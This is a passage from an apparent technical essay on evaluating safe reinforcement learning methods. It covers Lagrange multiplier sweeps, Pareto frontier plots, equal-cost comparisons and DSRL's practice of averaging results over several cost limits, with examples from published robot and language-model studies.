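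Real training also doesn't meet the "any randomised policy" assumption because the policy is a neural network. Paternain and colleagues showed that if the network can approximate every policy to within an error ε in each state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The loss grows further if the learning algorithm doesn't find the best policy for a given λ. They tested this on a small grid with a safe bridge and an unsafe one. The gap vanished when an exact solver found the best policy at each λ, but when they made the policy too coarse, the agent couldn't learn to reach the goal.

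They also admitted that the usual networks don't satisfy their condition. Most output only the average, and sometimes the spread, of a single bell-shaped distribution over actions. If the two routes pass to the left and right of a block of shelves, such a policy can't steer left four times in seven and right otherwise, and its average steering angle may point at the shelves.

Requiring more than safety on average can also bring the gap back. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that must perform well in the worst of several possible environments. In its worked example, the gap is above zero but disappears when there is only one possible environment.

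### Twenty-five multipliers on eight tasks

The theory does not establish how much of this affects the standard benchmarks. Spoor and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far, in a study first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used four navigation tasks with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) and four velocity tasks (the hopper, the two-legged walker, the cheetah and the ant). On each task they trained PPO at 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about 21 per cent larger than the one before, with ten seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run. They also trained PPO at two cost limits per task in three ways: with a fixed multiplier read off the sweep for that limit, with the gradient update, and with the PID update. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core processor. Few authors would have enough compute to do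 this for every method in a comparison.

Circle's curve was steep at low cost and then nearly flat. Button's was close to a straight line, so each extra unit of permitted cost added about the same return. The hopper's was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

The hopper's curve can't be the true frontier, because it flattens and then steepens. Choosing at random between a policy from the low-cost end and one from the high-cost end would beat its middle section. The sweep therefore shows what PPO found, which is worse than what was achievable, and smoothing or noise between seeds may account for some of the shape. Spoor and colleagues gave the same explanation for two small regions, on Push and on the hopper, where a higher multiplier went with a slightly higher return.

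Spoor and colleagues use the slope of the curve to measure how restrictive a limit is. The slope is more informative than the limit itself within one task, but it is harder to interpret across tasks. They describe the velocity tasks as more restrictive because their curves are steeper, but they also attribute the steepness to the scale of the returns, which run into the thousands. Dividing all the rewards by 100 would flatten the curve without changing what the robot gives up.

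Even with the rescaling that Stooke and colleagues proposed, the multiplier Spoor and colleagues chose for a cost limit of 25 varied by task, from 0.73 on Push to 2.31 on Goal and 4.33 on Button. On Goal, lowering the limit to 10 raised the multiplier to 4.67.

These are their results on three of the tasks, with return first and cost second:

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
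|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.42 / 3.91 | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| Walker | 25 | 2,669 / 2.96 | 3,128 / 22.64 | 3,132 / 29.82 |
| Walker | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |

If the winner is the method with the highest return within the limit, the fixed multiplier wins on Circle at a limit of 10 and PID wins at 25. On Goal, the gradient update wins at 10 and no method wins at 25, where two of the three miss the limit by about half a unit. On the walker, the gradient update wins at both limits. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the gradient update wins seven, PID six and the fixed multiplier two. The winner changes between the two limits on six of the eight tasks. Some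 of these changes are probably due to chance, since the differences in return are often smaller than the spread between seeds, but they don't support a claim that one update rule is generally better.

PID's result on Goal at a limit of 10 is odd because its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit, and its return was close to what all three versions earned at a limit of 25. The multiplier λ may have grown too slowly to reach the level it needed, because Spoor and colleagues set $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to zero. If λ updates once per 20,000 steps, the whole run has 1,750 updates, and an excess of 17 needs almost 600 of them to raise the running-sum part of λ by 1.

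The fixed multiplier did worse than one might expect, given how much computation went into choosing it. On Circle with a limit of 25, it ended at a cost of 4.75, leaving most of the allowance unused. Spoor and colleagues attribute the smaller deviations to smoothing of the curves from which they read the multipliers. Another possible cause is the skipped middle described in the warehouse example, and the cheetah's results fit it. At a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Seven runs near zero and three around 950 would produce almost exactly those figures. The published averages don't show whether that happened, but if it did, the point at 284 is an average over seeds that learned different policies, and no single run learned a policy with that cost.

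Their advice is to test every Lagrangian method at several limits, with at least one on a steep part of the curve and one on a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker, cheetah, ant | 5, 400 |

The recommended limits don't include the customary 25 for any task. Spoor and colleagues compared the update rules at only five of the 17 recommended limits (Push at 10 and the four velocity tasks at 400), so nobody knows yet how the rules would rank at the other 12. Combining results from several limits into one verdict is a separate problem.

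Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a steep slope shows that a limit is restrictive, which doesn't mean that the task is hard to learn. They also acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting and relied almost entirely on PPO. When they replaced PPO with SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience) in a smaller trial on Circle, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, they got a different and less favourable curve. A frontier from a sweep therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

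### When a higher penalty brings less safety

With perfect training, raising the multiplier can never raise the cost. Suppose policy 1 is the best at $\lambda_1$ and policy 2 is the best at a higher value, $\lambda_2$. Then

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1,$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the policies' returns and costs. Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$, so $C_2$ can't be larger than $C_1$. A sweep in which cost clearly rises with λ is therefore evidence that training went wrong somewhere.

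Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, came across something similar with a simulated hybrid vehicle. Their agent runs the engine for 3,605 steps and must finish with the battery's charge within 0.002 of 0.55. They varied the multiplier on the final error and recorded how often the agent met the target, averaged over the last fifth of training:

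| Multiplier | Target met |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.8% |
| 350 | 79.7% |
| 1,000 | 49.2% |

They attribute the rise to a multiplier of 100 giving too weak a signal to learn from. A multiplier of 1,000 makes the penalty at the last step so large that the training updates become erratic. The optimiser is the more likely problem, but a reader who saw only the last two rows might conclude that caution leads to worse results on this task. Stooke and colleagues had already warned that a large λ changes the policy too much, so they divided the whole objective by 1 + λ.

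The sweep used a single seed. At the multiplier setting of 350, four seeds ranged from 66.9 to 84.0 per cent, so a fall of 30 points exceeds the variation between seeds there, though training at 1,000 may vary more. The numbers in the table are caps on an adaptive multiplier, and the method also ranks the runs in each batch by how well they met the target, so this isn't a pure multiplier sweep. The inequality above applies to the average penalised error, whereas Rownak and colleagues counted how often the error was small enough.

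### Many points from one trained model

Because a full sweep takes so much computation, some researchers train once and vary λ afterwards. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this for teams of agents that must spread out over a set of targets without colliding. Their network learns to estimate two quantities for each action, the future task reward and a future constraint reward that becomes more negative with more collisions. When choosing an action, the agents add λ times the second estimate to the first. In the paper's example, action A has estimates of 10 and −5, and action B has 9 and −1. At λ = 0 the agent takes A. At λ = 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the agent switches to B without retraining.

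The experiments used teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents. With three agents and λ between 0.05 and 1, the team covered 70 to 82 per cent of the targets at 93 to 99 per cent safety, and no competing method had a point in that region. The competing methods needed a new training run for every point, and most had three points at most, so their curves were far less likely to include a good trade-off. With ten agents, one competing method matched the new method's coverage at some settings, but its results varied much more between evaluation runs.

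The ends of the curve were also irregular here, and moderate multipliers dominated both extremes. With λ near zero, several agents chased the same target, which reduced coverage and increased collisions. At λ = 5 and above, the agents dodged so erratically that they could cause new collisions.

Training only once makes the constraint estimate less accurate. The estimate assumes that after the current action the agents will go back to chasing reward and ignoring collisions, but when λ is above zero they will continue to take collisions into account, so the estimate is too pessimistic. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this error is conservative, but they concede that their convergence guarantees don't strictly cover the agents' final behaviour. A curve traced this way may lie below the one they would get by training a separate model at each λ, a comparison they didn't make.

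In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues introduced an alternative that gives the policy λ as an extra input and trains it on many values, so that it learns the right behaviour for each. They kept updating the multiplier while the trained agent was in use, and the agent switched between behaviours as its shortfalls built up. In a task that required the agent to patrol four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the time, all 100 test runs met every requirement. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues consider this version sounder in theory but expect it to need more training data, and they left testing it to future work.

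## Pareto plots and the difference between a better method and a more cautious one

Sweeping two methods produces a curve for each, so a reader can see which has the higher return at a given cost. Many published plots don't allow this comparison because they show at least one method as a single point.

### Reading the plot

With cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical one, the best corner of the plot is the top left. A vertical and a horizontal line through the baseline's point divide the plot into quarters. A new method in the top-left quarter dominates the baseline, and the baseline dominates any method in the bottom-right quarter. A new method in the bottom-left quarter is safer but has a lower return, and one in the top-right quarter has a higher return but is less safe. In these two cases, one point per method isn't enough to tell which is better, because the baseline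 might have reached the same point under a different cost limit.

The layout isn't standard, so the axes are worth checking. *Seeing Before Colliding*, the racing study, puts return on the horizontal axis, and the best corner is the bottom right. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts reward on the vertical axis and cost on the horizontal one, but describes a frontier closer to the origin as better. That is right for cost but wrong for reward, since an agent that earns no reward and incurs no cost sits exactly at the origin.

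"Our method is safer" can mean that the method sits at a more cautious point on the baseline's trade-off curve, or that it shifts the curve outward, achieving higher return at the same cost.

### Comparing at equal cost

To find out which has happened, a researcher can sweep the baseline's own setting and compare the two methods at equal cost:

1. Find the setting that controls how cautious the baseline is, usually the cost limit or the multiplier.
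2. Retrain the baseline at several values, until some of its points have a lower cost than the new method and some have a higher one.
3. Estimate the baseline's return at the new method's cost from the nearest point on each side.
4. Compare this estimate with the new method's return, allowing for the spread between seeds.

If the two nearest baseline points have costs $C_1$ and $C_2$ and returns $R_1$ and $R_2$, the straight-line estimate at cost $C$ is

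$$R_{\text{base}}(C) = R_1 + \frac{C - C_1}{C_2 - C_1}\,(R_2 - R_1).$$

A new method with cost $C$ improves the frontier at that cost if its return is clearly above $R_{\text{base}}(C)$. It may still be worse at other costs, so it needs a sweep too.

Even if a new method dominates the baseline's published point, it may only be more cautious, not better. Suppose the baseline has a return of 10 at a cost of 40, and the new method has the same return at a cost of 20. If the baseline's curve is flat between costs of 20 and 40, the baseline would also have earned 10 at a cost of 20 under a stricter cost limit. This could easily happen on Circle, where Spoor and colleagues found that return hardly rose once the cost was above about 20.

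### A coin flip between two settings

Suppose a baseline has a return of 6 and a cost of 10 under a strict limit, and a return of 12 and a cost of 30 under a loose one. A new method has a return of 8 and a cost of 20. None of the three points dominates another, so a plot would show all three on the Pareto frontier.

An operator could flip a coin before each episode to choose between the two baseline policies. The average cost would be (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and the average return would be (6 + 12)/2 = 9. This mixture has the same cost as the new method and a higher return, so it dominates that method. Using the loose-limit policy in a third of episodes would match the new method's return of 8 at a cost of 16.7. Mixing is possible here for the same reason as in the warehouse, and it needs no further training. On averages alone, an operator who already has the two baseline policies has no use for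 the new method.

A plot should therefore join the baseline's points with straight lines, and readers should compare the new method with the lines as well as the points. In Safety Gym's main results, all five methods are Pareto-efficient on return and cost rate, including plain PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost. If random mixtures of the methods are also allowed, only PPO stops being Pareto-efficient. Choosing at random between TRPO and CPO before training, with a 99 per cent chance of TRPO, gives the same expected cost rate as PPO and an expected return of about 1.09, compared with PPO's 1.0.

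Choosing between two policies by coin flip can meet a limit on average cost but may be unacceptable in individual episodes, and a plot of averages can't show this. If each policy's cost hardly varies between episodes, the mixture has a cost of about 10 in half its episodes and 30 in the other half, while the new method stays near 20. If somebody gets hurt whenever an episode's cost exceeds 25, that happens in half of the mixture's episodes and none of the new method's.

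This reply is strong when the average limit is only a stand-in for a stricter requirement, as it often is. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in language-model training in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. They start by requiring every possible response to stay within the cost limit. Because neural networks are hard to train under that requirement, they follow many earlier researchers and limit only the average cost. Someone who wanted the original requirement has good reason to reject the coin flip.

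But the reply needs evidence about individual episodes. The new method's average cost of 20 could come from episodes with costs of 0 and 40, which would be worse than the coin flip for anyone worried about costs above 30. And if a benchmark limits average cost, the coin flip satisfies that limit, so a method that can't beat the coin flip hasn't advanced the frontier by that benchmark's standard.

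### A racing baseline that ignored its limit

*Seeing Before Colliding*, by Tetteh and Fleming, sets out to run the equal-cost test. A simulated car drives on a track with barricades in the racing line. Each step in contact with a barrier adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode. A vision-language model compares the camera image with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and produces a danger score, which raises the Lagrange multiplier before the car has hit anything. A confidence gate weakens the model's influence when the image is ambiguous.

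The baseline is a Lagrangian agent that gets the same kind of camera-based reward bonus but doesn't use the danger score to adjust its multiplier. These are the results at three limits:

| Agent | Limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Baseline | 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| Baseline | 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |
| New agent | 25 | 31.8 | 22.5 |

As the limit fell from 35 to 25 to 15, the baseline's excess over it grew from 11.5 to 15.7 to 27.5. The excess grew because the car's behaviour barely changed as the limit fell, not because the car drove more dangerously. The small differences in cost mean little, because the result for 25 averages three seeds, while the results for 15 and 35 come from one seed. With that same seed, the baseline's cost at a limit of 25 was 47.5.

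Tetteh and Fleming conclude that their agent is off the baseline's frontier, not just at a stricter point on it. The sweep supports only the narrower claim that lowering the limit doesn't make this baseline cautious. The new agent has a cost of 22.5, while every baseline point has a cost above 40, so there is no baseline return at a similar cost to compare with the agent's. Tetteh and Fleming say that a lower cost without "a commensurate drop" in return would be evidence of a genuine benefit, but their agent's cost is 45 per cent lower than the baseline's at a limit of 25 and its return is 50 per cent lower. In the main text they describe the result as "not a Pareto improvement", which seems fairer.

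The coin flip allows a rough comparison that the sweep couldn't. A parked car should have a cost of 0 and a return of at least about 0. If an operator used the baseline policy in 55 per cent of episodes and left the car parked in the rest, the average cost would be about 22.5 and the average return about 35. This is a poor way to race, and the car would exceed the limit in most of the episodes in which it moved, but it meets the average limit and its return is higher than the new agent's 31.8.

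The comparison also depends on which baseline the researcher sweeps. Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of CPO with the same camera-based bonus, and it reached a return of 63.9 at a cost of 30.9. Mixing that policy with a parked car would give a return of about 47 at the new agent's cost. Sweeping the baseline most similar to the agent is the right way to test whether the danger score helps, but Tetteh and Fleming would need to compare the agent with the best earlier points from any method to learn whether it achieves something new.

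They also doubled the step size with which the multiplier responds to excess cost. With the danger score in use and the confidence gate removed, the average return was 63.9 and the average cost 20.1. This agent dominates their main agent on average, though two of its three runs exceeded the cost limit. The natural control would be the baseline with the same doubled step size, but they ran that on a version of the environment without the vision-language signal and with a smaller reward scale. Its return there was 0.2 and its cost 33.0, but the two returns aren't comparable because the environments differ.

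A more basic problem is that the training returns probably measure a safety bonus much more than progress round the track. During training, the agent's reward includes 0.1 times a score for how safe the camera image looks. The danger scores, which come from the same kind of calculation, were around 0.6. A safety score of that size would add about 60 to the return over 1,000 steps, which is nearly all of the baseline's 63.8. The confidence gate shrinks this bonus, so it would lower the reported return even if the car drove as before. In held-out test episodes, the new agent's average return was 0.07, against 0.10 for a plain Lagrangian agent. An equal-cost test can't work unless return measures the same thing for both methods.

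### SHAPO across starting multipliers

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested a change to the training update that researchers can add to existing safe-learning methods. Before each update, SHAPO looks for a nearby policy that would do worse, calculates the direction of improvement from there, and applies it to the current policy. In a simplified case, the paper showed that this gives more weight to rare actions that turn out badly and less to rare actions that turn out well, which should make the agent more careful where it has little experience.

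Their main plot covers four tasks: Goal and Button with the Point robot, and two walking tasks in which falling counts as unsafe. Each baseline appears as a circle and its SHAPO version as a star, with ellipses showing the standard error over five seeds. They report that SHAPO consistently improved "either safety, task performance, or both". SHAPO dominates the baseline's chosen setting where the star is better on both measures, but where it is better on only one, SHAPO may have just moved along the baseline's trade-off curve.

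For one baseline, the PID version of the Lagrangian method, Mani and colleagues also varied the starting value of the multiplier, with and without SHAPO. They found that SHAPO improved on the plain method at every starting value and expanded its frontier, and that this held under a different schedule for SHAPO's pessimism during training. This is much better evidence than the circles and stars because it shows several points for the plain method. The fair comparison is still between the two curves at equal cost. Two runs with the same starting multiplier can end up at different costs, so comparing them in pairs could again favor the more cautious method.

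The starting multiplier is an unusual setting to sweep because the PID rule keeps adjusting the multiplier throughout training, so the starting value mostly affects how careful the agent is early on. That suits the cost axis Mani and colleagues used on the navigation tasks, which is the cost rate over all of training. Each point therefore pairs the return at the end of training with the cost incurred by every policy along the way, so it doesn't describe a single policy. The sweep gives little evidence about whether SHAPO would produce a better final policy under a different cost limit, since the limit on those tasks stayed at 10.

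Without a sweep of the other baselines' settings, it is hard to rule out that SHAPO works partly by making the agent more cautious. Mani and colleagues kept each baseline's settings fixed and searched for the best strength of the SHAPO adjustment. They argue that the baseline therefore determines the trade-off and SHAPO adds a separate improvement. But they also write that tuning the strength lets them "directly control the desired safety–efficiency tradeoff". If so, a baseline with a stricter limit might match a star on the plot, and only the PID experiment provides some evidence against this.

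### Efficient points that nobody wants

A motionless agent is often Pareto-efficient, because a rival can dominate it only by earning some return at no more cost. At the other end of the frontier, an agent that ignores cost is efficient if it has the highest return. So a method can be on the frontier even if its robot does nothing or drives through every hazard.

A stuck agent can be on the Pareto frontier even if it is not perfectly safe. When Tetteh and Fleming retrained the plain Lagrangian agent in a clean version of the racing environment, it made almost no progress and finished with a return of 0.1 and a cost of 20.9. Their own agent had a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5. If these figures are comparable, neither agent dominates the other, because the stalled agent's cost is lower by 1.6. The stalled agent is no longer on the frontier if episodes can be split between their agent and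 a parked car. Using their agent in 93 per cent of episodes and the parked car in the rest gives a return of about 29.5 at the stalled agent's cost. The parked car stays on the frontier because costs cannot be negative.

The number of points plotted for each method also matters. Suppose two methods have the same curve, but one is plotted at ten settings and the other only at its default. The first will cover long stretches of the curve where the second has no points, and a reader may conclude that the second can't operate there. The multi-agent experiments by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues had this imbalance. Their method can produce many points easily, which is an advantage, but a separate one from having a better curve.

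Authors can also pool many policies and draw one frontier around them. Dong and colleagues did this in a study of safety rules written in ordinary language, such as "don't touch lava more than three times". Their system reads the rule and estimates a cost for each step, while the standard approach gives the agent a cost only when it breaks the rule, which also ends the episode. They trained three algorithms with each kind of cost on a grid world and a robot navigation task. They then plotted frontiers from 200 policies per kind of cost, and the frontier for estimated costs looked better.

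Dong and colleagues don't explain how they collected the 200 policies. They could be different seeds, different settings or snapshots from the same training runs, and these would mean different things. A frontier drawn through snapshots of one run, for example, shows what the agent passed through on its way to a final policy. The plot also doesn't identify which algorithm supplied which point. Their table of averages is more informative (reward first, then the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule):

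| Algorithm | Grid, standard cost | Grid, estimated cost | Navigation, standard cost | Navigation, estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2.71 / 0.61 | 2.70 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.19 |
| CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 0.40 | 2.01 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.11 |
| FOCOPS | 1.53 / 0.58 | 1.52 / 0.48 | −0.63 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 0.10 |

If someone pooled these averages for estimated costs, only PPO-Lag would be on the frontier for the grid, and only CPPO-PID and FOCOPS would be on the frontier for the navigation task. FOCOPS would be included despite earning almost no reward, because it broke the rule in 10 per cent of episodes rather than 11. A gap between two pooled frontiers could therefore reflect which algorithm happened to do well as much as which kind of cost the agents learned from.

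Comparing within each row avoids this problem. In all six comparisons, the agents using estimated costs broke the rule less often, and in five of them the reward was nearly unchanged. Strict dominance is too demanding a test here. PPO-Lag on the grid fails it because its reward fell from 2.71 to 2.70, although the spread was 0.11 and the violation rate more than halved. The table can't show whether the standard cost would have done as well under a stricter limit, because each algorithm has only one entry per kind of cost.

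### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The same questions come up when researchers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score highly on the reward model. Safe RLHF adds a cost model, which learns from separate judgements of which response is more harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the problem as

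$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, $r$ and $c$ are the helpfulness and harm scores, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Safe RLHF tackles it with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier, as in the robot tasks.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, developed a related method called MOPO, which maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Agnihotri plotted MOPO's frontier under a range of harmlessness thresholds, alongside baselines. Higher harmlessness is better, so the threshold is a minimum and the best corner of such a plot is the top right. Otherwise this is a limit sweep, and the equal-cost test becomes a comparison of helpfulness at equal harmlessness. For a baseline that adds the two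 scores with fixed weights, one would sweep the weights instead.

Compare this with the language-model experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, which has one result per method:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| RLSF | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PbCRL, the paper's own method, dominates the other three. The paper describes this as "shifting the entire Pareto frontier upward", but one point per method isn't enough to support a claim about an entire frontier. The lead over Safe RLHF is small, and the table doesn't show how the two would compare under a stricter or looser limit.

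The PPO row is odd because PPO trained only for reward, yet it earned much less reward than Safe RLHF, which also had to keep its cost down. With perfect training, adding a constraint can't improve the objective. PPO's training may have fallen well short of the best it could do, or Safe RLHF may have earned its extra reward by drifting further from the starting model. RLHF normally includes a penalty for this drift, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it out as part of the Safe RLHF objective. A plot of helpfulness against harmlessness doesn't show drift, so a fair comparison should also check that the models have drifted by similar amounts.

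The paper's explanation is that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in this setting. Even without a cost model, PPO's responses beat the starting model's on harmlessness in 60.7 per cent of comparisons. If so, these models may not yet have reached the part of the curve where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other, and a method could improve on both by training more effectively. That would still be useful, but it would be little evidence of how the method handles a real conflict between the goals, such as a request for detailed help with something dangerous.

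*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues against treating safety as a trade-off, because this can lead to unacceptable responses in sensitive domains. Its method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the cost limit, then runs a separate safety test using an upper confidence bound on the model's cost. A model that looks good on a frontier plot could fail this test if its measured cost is just under the limit, because the measurement might be too low by chance.

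## Averaging results over several cost limits

Plotting several operating points per method takes up a lot of room when a benchmark has dozens of tasks. DSRL ("datasets for safe reinforcement learning") runs every method at three cost limits and reports the average. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built it in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* for offline learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. They trained several safe-learning algorithms under many different limits, recorded the episodes and thinned out near-duplicates, so the data include both careful and reckless behavior. Of DSRL's 38 tasks, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (similar robot tasks with shorter episodes) and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

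### From three limits to two numbers

Liu and colleagues call their procedure "constraint variation evaluation". They test each method on each task at three limits, with three random seeds and 20 test episodes. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. They then rescale a policy's return $R$ and cost $C$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon},$$

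where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero when the limit $d$ is zero. The formula for return ignores cost, so $r_{\max}$ may come from a very unsafe episode and a feasible policy may have no way of reaching 1.

Each number in the results table is an average over cost limits, seeds and episodes. Methods with an average normalised cost below 1 count as safe and are shown in bold, and the safe method with the highest return is shown in blue.

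Earlier studies had tested agents at a single limit, and Liu and colleagues wanted to see how well an algorithm adapts to different ones. Testing at several limits also makes it harder to report results selectively. Spoor and colleagues found that the winning method changed between two limits on six of eight tasks, so an author who reports only one limit can pick one that favors their method.

Liu and colleagues compare their average to the area under a curve, which measures how well a classifier, such as a spam filter, performs across all its possible cut-offs. The comparison works fairly well for return because each limit is double the one before, so the average return is roughly the average height of the return curve when the limits are plotted on a logarithmic scale. It works less well for cost. A classifier's curve pairs two measurements at every cut-off, whereas DSRL averages return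 and cost separately, so the reader can't tell which return went with which cost. DSRL's average cost also has a pass mark, which an area under a curve lacks.

### A policy that ignores its limit

Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 whatever the limit.

| Limit | Normalised cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | No |
| 20 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Average | 0.875 | Marked safe |

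For any constant cost $C$, the average is

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{40}\right) \approx \frac{C}{17.1},$$

so every constant cost up to about 17.1 passes. (This is the harmonic mean of the three limits.) On Safety-Gymnasium, where the limits are twice as high, the figure is about 34.3. A robot can therefore have a cost of 34 under a limit of 20 and still appear in bold.

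This happened in Liu and colleagues' own results. Their simplest baseline, BC-All, imitates every recorded episode, safe or unsafe. It has no setting for the limit, so its cost should be the same at all three limits apart from chance, and multiplying its average by 34.3 recovers that cost. The table marks BC-All as safe on seven of the 38 tasks. On these four, it almost certainly broke the strictest limit:

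| Task | Average normalised cost | Implied cost | Normalised cost at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1, Point | 0.95 | 32.6 | 1.63 |
| Push, level 2, Point | 0.91 | 31.2 | 1.56 |
| Push, level 2, Car | 0.90 | 30.9 | 1.54 |
| Push, level 1, Point | 0.61 | 20.9 | 1.05 |

Liu and colleagues rank safety compliance as the primary requirement and write that an agent "must not violate any safety constraints". An average below 1 is a much weaker condition. Because normalised costs can't be negative, an average over three limits supports only these conclusions about a single task:

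- If it is above 1, the method broke at least one limit.
- If it is at or below 0.33, the method met all three.
- If it is in between, the method may or may not have broken one.

A method that ignores the cost limit meets all three limits only if its average is at most 0.58, which is the strictest limit divided by the harmonic mean of the three.

Ignoring the limit isn't always a fault. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LSPC, a method that learns which actions in the data lead to low cost and then looks for high returns among them. LSPC doesn't use the limit, as Koirala and colleagues state, but they scored it at DSRL's three limits for consistency. The version that aims for higher returns had an average cost below 0.58 on 26 of 28 tasks and just above it on the other two (0.60 and 0.62), so it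 probably met every limit almost everywhere. But it can't get higher returns when someone loosens the limit, and the average doesn't show this either.

### Returns earned over the limit

The average return includes whatever a method earned while it was breaking a limit. Suppose two methods have exactly the same trade-off curve, but only one of them follows the limit:

| Limit | Follows the limit (return / cost) | Ignores the limit (return / cost) |
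|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 / 9.5 | 0.70 / 15 |
| 20 | 0.75 / 19 | 0.70 / 15 |
| 40 | 0.80 / 38 | 0.70 / 15 |
| Average, with cost normalised | 0.65 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.875 |

The method that ignores the limit has the better average on both measures, and a DSRL table would mark it as the best safe method. Its advantage comes entirely from the strictest limit, where it earned 0.70 by exceeding that limit by 50 per cent. If returns earned over the limit counted as zero, its average would drop to 0.47. That rule would bring back the sudden jump of single-limit rankings, but it would stop a method from raising its average by breaking the limit.

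*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for cost limits of 20 and 40. On a task in which a drone flies along a corridor, the method BEAR-Lag had a return of −0.03 and no cost at a limit of 20. At 40 it had a return of 0.87 and a cost three times the limit. The method achieved nothing at one limit and was badly unsafe at the other, but its average return of 0.42 looks like moderate success.

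### Averaging over tasks as well

DSRL's tables also have a summary row for each suite, which averages each task's average results. CDT (constrained decision transformer) is a model that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs. Its average normalised cost on the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the main table is 1.01, just above the limit of 1. CDT exceeded the limit on nine of those tasks, by 41 per cent on average. Very low costs on other tasks offset this, especially 0.01 for the simulated cheetah and 0.06 for the two-legged walker, but staying under the speed limit in the cheetah task doesn't make a wheeled robot any less likely to drive through a hazard in another task.

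Ray and colleagues' violation measure cannot fall below zero, so results under the limit do not offset results over it. With the same floor, CDT's average excess across the 15 tasks would be at least 24 per cent of the limit.

The summary row also depends on which tasks are included. Liu and colleagues' average for CDT on all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks is 1.06. Koirala and colleagues reprinted the same CDT results for only 11 of the tasks, which lowered the average to 0.85, below the pass mark of 1. CDT was above 1 on five of those 11 tasks. Koirala and colleagues probably didn't choose the tasks to make CDT look better, since it was a rival to their own method.

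Even the benchmark's designers, Liu and colleagues, overstated how consistently BC-Safe meets the cost limit. They wrote that the method, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the limit, "consistently delivers costs below the threshold of 1 across all tasks". In the summary rows, its average costs for the three suites are below 1 (0.75, 0.82 and 0.58), but in the full table its cost is above 1 on seven of the 38 tasks, and above 3 on two of those.

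### One model for every limit

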